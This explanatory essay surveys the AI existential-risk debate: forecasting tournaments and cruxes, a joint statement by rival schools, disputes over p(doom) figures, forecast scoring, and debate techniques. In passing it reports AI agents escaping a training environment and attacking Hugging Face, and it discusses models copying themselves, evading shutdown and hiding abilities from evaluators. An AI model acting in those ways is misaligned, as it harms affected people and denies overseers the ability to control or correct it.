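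The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy tiny, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than most because it excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, which here means events by 2030 that would change their estimates. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls and occasionally intervened when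 a discussion became combative.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
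| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups ended slightly closer together, but persuasion explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who was correcting a typing error.

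### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the 33 most promising, participants spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four questions.

To see how to value a question, suppose Maya thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Tom thinks the chance is 1 percent. They consider whether independent evaluators will conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

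| | Maya | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 50% | 10% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 points |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they don't | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points |

The last row follows from the others, because a person's present estimate must equal the average of their two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. For Maya, (20 − 0.5 × 26) / 0.5 = 14. For Tom, (1 − 0.1 × 5.5) / 0.9 = 0.5.

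The expected gap depends on how likely the event is, and Maya and Tom disagree about that too. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two views by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Maya's odds are 1 to 1 and Tom's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. The expected gap is 0.25 × 20.5 + 0.75 × 13.5, or 15.25 points. Resolving this crux would therefore remove an expected 3.75 of the 19 points, about a fifth of their disagreement.

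Maya and Tom can both welcome the answer, because each expects it to bring the other's estimate closer to their own. By Maya's probabilities, Tom's estimate will rise to 3 percent on average, while hers will stay at 20 percent. By Tom's probabilities, Maya's estimate will fall to 15.2 percent on average, while his will stay at 1 percent. Agreeing on a crux is therefore easier than it sounds, and neither person has to doubt their own view to do it.

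The real cruxes were much weaker than this one. The best was almost the same question: whether the evaluation group now called METR, or a similar one, would find these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and "Yael", a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and said it would move him only to 0.22 percent. Yael gave it a 31.5 percent chance, and would go up to 30.5 percent if it happened and down to 19.4 percent if it didn't. By the calculation used for Maya and Tom, the gap between Blake and Yael would shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.7. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get a reduction of 5.35 percent, to 21.48 points.

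Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators do not conclude that models can replicate, gather resources and evade deactivation outside a test, which would reassure the concerned group a little. If evaluators did reach that conclusion, Blake and Yael would end up further apart. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to this question but doesn't clearly settle it. The agents escaped and coordinated, but evaluators would also have to conclude that models have all three abilities outside a test.

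No question resolving by 2030 could have moved most of the sceptics far in expectation, because their estimates were so low. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1 percent. A sceptic can therefore be open to evidence even if a crux has a low value. If evaluators did find the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would multiply their estimate by ten.

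Several questions that people often argue about had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year until 2030, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, so this question would be expected to widen the gap.

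That could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Either way, it makes joint work harder, because evidence from one group's experts can do little to persuade people who don't consider them experts on the question.

### Why the gap remained

The researchers tested four explanations. The first was that the groups had misunderstood each other, but they mostly hadn't. When participants were asked for the three best arguments on each side, the ones they gave for the other side mostly matched that side's own. However, one reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list omits its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because the sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires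 many things to go wrong, so each group was asking the other to prove a long chain of events.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did disagree about how likely many events were, but learning the outcome of any one of them would close only a small part of the gap. The participants didn't forecast combinations of events, and several surprises at once might change their views much more.

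Long-term expectations explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in most cognitive work by 2100, and they gave fairly similar odds of something terrible happening within a thousand years. The concerned group put most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over centuries because they thought that AI would take longer to gain physical capabilities, that the last few human tasks would be hard to automate, and that killing everyone is difficult. But the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't explain the whole gap, since the groups were also far apart on the chance that AI would kill 60 percent of humanity.

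The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted unless real examples supported them. Pessimists on the podcast also used slightly more premises than optimists, an average of 5.85 against 5.47.

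Readers disagreed about how to interpret this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than pointing out that it has never happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people who have good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. His reply is reasonable, but most evidence of forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within about two years, and it is unclear how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

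The project was small, and the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so it can't show how ordinary listeners would respond. It also had no comparison group that read the same material without meeting an opponent. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The participants worked in private, the report doesn't name them, and the organisers paid them for their time, so they had far less reason than a politician or a podcast guest to defend a position for an audience. They still remained about as far apart as before, which suggests that grandstanding isn't the only source of the disagreement, though it may make the public argument nastier.

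The two groups were closer on how seriously to take the danger. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity. People may therefore be able to agree on a policy even if they never agree on the probability.

### A joint text from two rival schools

In 2025, two opposing groups looked for that kind of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini talked with both sides and drafted a statement, which the others rewrote until they all accepted it. Asterisk magazine published it that November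 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the agreement depends on defining "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within a decade.

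| Both sides accept | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| AI systems may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests) by 2027 or 2028 | How much such scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Whether engineers will fix this within about ten years or much later |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether it will come soon afterwards: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
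| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether it will then become more important than any earlier technology |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control a superhuman system |

They also agree on a good deal of policy. Both sides think that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers, that companies should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that governments should protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. They agree that ordinary use of AI in the economy is generally good. They also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence.

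The events of 2026 supported some of these claims and cast doubt on others. The forecast about benchmarks looks accurate, even for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features. The attack on Hugging Face illustrated why both sides wanted people to treat AI systems as possibly misaligned. Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company, which was a step towards the independent scrutiny that both sides recommended.

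But the same attack fits poorly with their shared expectation that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and couldn't act alone for long. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*) and cautioned that those without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. If the results hold up, they contradict this prediction unless mathematics doesn't count as science or people directed much of the work. The most important shared forecasts, about strong AGI and daily life in 2029, can't be judged yet.

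The statement doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Nobody recorded the participants' views beforehand, and some points of agreement, such as the value of expertise in government, probably needed no negotiation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side rejects six of its opponents' central claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that society can manage the danger by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Part of a guide on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground is hard to find.

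In July 2025, three of the six (Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini) spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Rosenberg and colleagues had run into a similar problem two years earlier. If rival theories make nearly the same predictions until AI can automate research, the evidence that could distinguish them may arrive at the same time as any danger. This makes the policies that both sides already support more valuable, because governments can adopt them without waiting to learn who was right.

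Kapoor and colleagues said they would keep working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures earlier. Language models might reduce the work such projects require. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether the models could organise the evidence, structure the debate and propose experiments in a dispute among psychologists (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

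The next set of cruxes will have to be precise. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test is concrete by the standards of this argument, but people could still disagree about whether a product met it. If an assistant handled email, travel and shopping but sometimes booked the wrong flight, some could say it passed and others that it failed. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the tasks, the acceptable error rate and a referee before the product exists.

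## Should people state a probability of catastrophe?

People in the AI dispute routinely put a percentage on the end of civilisation, their *p(doom)*, although it is harder for two sides to agree in advance on how to judge that forecast than on what would count as a working personal assistant. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some well-known estimates: 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 from Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers, presumably including himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling".

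### Three versions of 10 percent

Some of these people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves everyone alive. Someone could consistently give 5 percent to extinction and 30 percent to such a loss of control. The date also matters, because a risk that stayed at 10 percent per decade would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. Forecasters also make different assumptions about how people will respond. If a forecaster allows for future laws and safety research, a low number may mean that she thinks AI is harmless, or that she thinks it is dangerous but expects people to deal with it in time.

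At least three estimates of about 10 percent circulated in 2026. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports one by Evan Hubinger and notes that it was his personal view, not Anthropic's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives another, the median answer of a panel of AI experts. The University of Queensland (2026) published the third, from a survey in which experts rated 24 kinds of risk.

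| | Hubinger | Expert panel | Queensland survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights |
| Deadline | Within a decade | By 2100 | Within five years |
| Condition | None stated | AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | Nobody acts to reduce the risk |
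| Figure | Over 10% | 10% (2% if progress is slow) | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The first two estimates differ much more than they appear to. If AI killed everyone within a decade, that would also count as the panel's milder event, so anyone who gives extinction more than a 10 percent chance must give the panel's event at least the same chance. But even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median for its event was only 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger's probability of extinction within ten years is at least twice the panel's median probability of a lesser disaster within about 24 years.

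Figures also change as people repeat them. Chen (2026) correctly credits Hubinger in the body of *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, but the headline attributes his number to Coxon and makes the deadline six years earlier.

Forecasters can misreport their own surveys too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20 percent for "rapid" while giving rapid progress almost no chance. The institute presented such answers as probabilities in *Introducing LEAP*, then revised it after readers objected.

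### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would keep the numbers out of policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing similar past events, a theory, or her own forecasting record, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

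Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a tiny estimate that describes only current technology.

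A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments do.

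Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI experts' estimates are also too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. If so, people have a reason to raise their estimates above their peers'.

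Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a good forecaster's estimate of 10 percent is not such a reason. Officials may also not understand the number. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

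Other critics worry about how people interpret and use such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, are concerned that if someone multiplies even 1 percent by all the people who might ever live, the product outweighs every present injustice.

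### What a refusal leaves undecided

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about the size of a risk nobody can measure. They had already answered part of this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, but that principle is about who has to give reasons and doesn't make the risk any smaller.

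Suppose a law on safety tests would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. The law is worth passing if that chance is above 1 percent, because half of 1 percent of $200 billion is $1 billion. A legislator who accepts these figures but votes against the law because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent, even if she has never stated a number. Two colleagues who put the risk at 5 and 30 percent can both vote for it without settling their differences. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter who is writing a doctoral thesis on the subject therefore recommends working out such thresholds before asking anyone for a p(doom). The method requires an estimate of how much the law would help, which may be just as uncertain, but it lets legislators see which guess their decision depends on.

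Some regulation already relies on probabilities of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make safeguards mandatory. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defended using probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress well.

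A single number hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. She knows that at least one side in six has a star, so her *belief* that she will roll one, in Lohn's terms, is 17 percent. The three sides she hasn't seen could also have stars, which would make four in total, so the *plausibility* of a star is 67 percent. If she has to name a probability, she might say 33 percent, because a third of the sides she has seen have stars.

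An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent might have strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing to disaster, or might be guessing from very little evidence either way. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. He admits that their answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that the methods for combining several experts' answers can give strange results.

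A 2026 essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence takes a middle position. Its author disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears do. She argues that science is like a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they are informative. It is slow, she says, because its purpose is to establish what everyone has to accept, whatever they believed beforehand.

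Persuading a sceptic that AI is dangerous can take very strong evidence. Evidence that is ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 10) would raise one person's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 53 percent, but a sceptic's from 0.1 percent to only 1 percent. To bring the sceptic to 99 percent, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as likely in the dangerous world. Scientists can gather evidence that strong, but it takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years later.

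The essay defends these strict standards because governments that relaxed them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI laws. It also warns that the standards could get people killed, since AI changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, when METR tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI helps programmers, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they feared being told to do their usual tasks without it. The author still hopes for a scientific consensus strong enough to justify technical standards in time. This position seems the most useful of the three, because a personal estimate can justify investigating or preparing long before it justifies compelling anyone else.

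### How to score a forecast

A forecaster builds a record by answering many questions whose answers later become known. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If she said 80 percent, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it doesn't. Lower scores are better on both.

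Suppose three people each give the same answer to ten questions, and eight of the ten events happen.

| Answer to every question | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The person who said 80 percent does best on both scores, and forecasters can generally expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The person who said 99 percent beats the one who always said 50 on the Brier score but comes last on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. That penalty is infinite when an event given zero probability happens. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.081 on real questions, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model tested at the time.

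### One event, and perhaps nobody to score it

Suppose Ines gives 10 percent to human extinction by 2100 and Karl gives it 0.1 percent. If humanity survives, Karl has the better Brier score, 0.000001 to her 0.01. But Ines gave survival a 90 percent chance and Karl gave it 99.9 percent, so survival favours him by a ratio of only 1.11. An observer who had trusted them equally should then give Karl a 53 percent chance of having been the better judge. Extinction would favour Ines by 100 to 1, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. Humanity would have to survive about 29 independent risks, with the same two forecasts for each, before the evidence favoured Karl by 20 to 1.

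Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions wouldn't show that someone's estimate of catastrophe is reliable either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1 percent. Being 95 percent sure that the first would outscore the second would take about 100 million forecasts from each using the logarithmic score, or a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

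That conclusion is too strong, because the two forecasters in their example answer different questions and one may get luckier ones. If both answered the same questions, the number would be nearer 100,000 for either score, by a rough calculation. A bigger exaggeration would show after far fewer questions. If Ines gave 10 percent to 29 unrelated events that Karl put at 0.1 percent, and none of them happened, the evidence would favour Karl by 20 to 1. But this would only show that Ines exaggerates the chance of events such as dam failures and coups. Whether it suggests that she also exaggerates the danger of AI depends on how similar the subjects are, which is the reference class problem again.

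### Bets and shorter questions

A bet gives people a reason not to exaggerate, but Ines can't collect her winnings if everyone is dead. Karl could instead pay her now and ask for the money back, with interest, if the world is still there. Suppose he gives her $1,000 for ten years, and a bank paying 4 percent a year would have turned it into $1,480. If Ines thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within those ten years, she should be willing to repay up to $1,645, or 5.1 percent annual interest, because she sees only a 90 percent chance of having to pay. A hundredfold disagreement about the end of the world therefore amounts to about one percentage point of interest, and Karl might want more than that to cover the risk that Ines doesn't pay him back.

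Bets on nearer events, such as whether an outside evaluator will catch a model copying itself by a given date, work better than bets on catastrophe. Both people will be around to settle the bet, and a public loss is embarrassing as well as expensive. But a rich campaigner can still afford to lose for the publicity, and someone who needs the money may refuse a good bet.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of milestones like these. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the panel of 339 experts behind one of the 10 percent figures. But questions precise enough to score can fail to capture what matters. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics,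 physics and computer science.

The best short-range questions are either cruxes, whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe, or questions about smaller disasters of the same kind. The expert panel's median probability was 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the superforecasters' was 70 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035. People will be able to score that forecast, but even several such events wouldn't show that one could kill everyone.

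### How the forecasters have done

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
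| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The four underestimates are closer to one mistake than four, because they all followed from language models improving faster than expected. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more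 accurate than a typical individual's.

The newer panel made similar mistakes. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while earlier models had together solved three.

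The following spring, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

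People who follow AI closely don't always err in this direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey about 2025 in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. Planned Obsolescence reports that its author's own answers to a survey about the same year were slightly too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

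Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI should probably put more weight on rapid progress. The panel's median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Leaving out the panel's intermediate scenario, someone who accepts those medians and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance should put her p(doom) at 3.6 percent. If she raises that chance to 60 percent, her p(doom) becomes 6.8 percent. This correction can't take her above 10 percent, and benchmark results can't show whether the 10 percent is right.

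In the tournament, the people who scored best on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the danger by citing the superforecasters' reputation, and their poor forecasts about mathematics tests don't prove that they are wrong about extinction.

### How to state a number

A researcher who wants to give a probability could say something like this:

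"I think there is a 3 to 15 percent chance that AI kills most people by 2050, if no government requires safety tests. My main reason is that nobody can check what a superhuman system is trying to do. I would halve the estimate if outside evaluators could reliably catch models hiding their abilities, and double it if AI began to run its own research unaided."

She has named the event, the deadline and the conditions, so a listener can tell whether her estimate conflicts with someone else's. The range shows that she is unsure, but she should also say whether that is because the evidence conflicts or because there is very little of it. Answering Lohn's extra questions would make this clear. Her reason gives opponents something to answer besides the number. Saying what would change her estimate makes it harder to use the figure as a sign of allegiance, because people can ask her in two years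 whether she has changed it.

Hubinger's post met part of this standard. He named the event and the deadline, and gave as his reason that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He didn't state any conditions, give an upper limit or say what would change his mind, all of which an interviewer could have asked about.

Sceptics should answer the same questions. An estimate of "less than 1 percent" also needs a deadline and a reason. Someone who says the risk is "completely unquantifiable", as Big Technology (2026) does, can still say which precautions are worth taking. Journalists rarely have room for all six parts, but the event and the deadline fit in a headline. People who have only a strong feeling can leave out the percentage and say they are frightened. Narayanan and Kapoor, who strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement, call it "admirably blunt" for not giving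 a percentage.

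## Which rules for arguing have been proposed, and do staged debates follow them?

A forecaster who states the event, the deadline and her reasons gives an opponent something to answer. Philosophers, economists and bloggers have proposed rules for answering, each aimed at a particular way arguments go wrong.

### Saying what the other side thinks

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives four rules that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic first restates her opponent's position so clearly and fairly that he wishes he had put it that way. She then lists their points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything she has learned from him. She may criticise only after these three steps. The first rule prevents her from attacking a caricature, and Dennett thinks the procedure makes the opponent more willing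 to listen.

An accelerationist replying to a supporter of a pause might first say that she is worried about companies trying to build something nobody knows how to control, not about today's chatbots. He could agree that OpenAI should have noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face before the victim did, and admit that he hadn't realised how little access the outside investigators got. Then he could argue that a pause would only help China.

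*Steelmanning* means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, which guards against winning by refuting a weak one. For example, a critic who finds the paperclip machine ridiculous should still answer the general version of the argument, which is that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test* in 2011 to check whether people understand their opponents as well as they think they do. Suppose five supporters of a ban on superintelligence and five accelerationists all write the case for the ban. Other supporters of the ban then read the ten essays and try to pick out the impostors. If these readers do no better than chance, the accelerationists have passed. Unlike someone who steelmans, the accelerationists don't judge their own success.

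Two sets of guidelines appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist movement. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* asks people to separate what they observed from what they inferred, to keep at least two explanations in mind, and to let others retract or rephrase a clumsy remark. It sets the highest standard for claims about what is in other people's minds. Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* overlaps with it and adds that people should be free to discuss one step of an argument on its own. For example, an accelerationist should be able to point out an error in an ally's chart without being taken to support a pause.

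### Double crux, step by step

Sabien also wrote the best-known description of *double crux*, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops. It is meant to keep people from arguing at length about points that wouldn't change either person's mind. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about, where either of them would change their answer to the main question if they changed their mind about the claim.

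Suppose Nadia is frightened of AI agents and Owen thinks the fear is exaggerated. They agree to discuss whether a law should require outside evaluators to approve the most capable agents before release, because "Are agents dangerous?" is too vague to start from. Nadia says yes and Owen says no. Each then privately writes down their reasons and asks of each reason, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my answer?"

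| Reason | Whose | Would they change their answer if it were false? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders would find serious faults that companies miss | Nadia's | Yes |
| AI companies care more about profit than safety | Nadia's | No: a well-meaning company could also overlook a fault |
| Outsiders would find almost nothing that companies miss | Owen's | Yes, if approval took weeks and not months |
| The law would let China overtake the United States | Owen's | No: he would oppose it even if China had no AI industry |

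They can now drop profit and China, which they might have spent the whole evening arguing about. Their double crux is whether outsiders find what companies miss, because their other two reasons give opposite answers to that question.

Next, they explain why they answer it differently. Nadia cites OpenAI's failure to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Owen points out that the agents escaped from a training environment, so a law about release wouldn't have applied to them. Nadia accepts this and changes her proposal to have evaluators work inside the companies during training. Owen prefers that because it needn't delay a release, but he still doubts the evaluators would find much.

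Finally, they look for a test. Engineers could plant ten serious faults in a model and give a company's team and an outside team the same time to search for them. If the outsiders find three or more faults that the company's team missed, Owen will support the law. If they find no such faults, Nadia will stop supporting it. If they find one or two, both will be less sure, but neither will change their answer.

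Nadia and Owen do better than the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose best crux would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair. This is partly because Nadia and Owen are arguing about a law rather than the fate of humanity by 2100, and partly because they are invented. Real people often have many weak reasons for a view, none of which is a crux by itself.

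### What researchers have tested

The most relevant research on tone is *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), by Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues. They trained an algorithm to recognise language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. Receptive writers hedge their claims, acknowledge what the other person said, mention agreement, and use affirmative statements more often than negative ones. A receptive alternative to "Nobody serious thinks agents will escape" is "I agree that the July attack was alarming, and I think better isolation would probably have prevented it."

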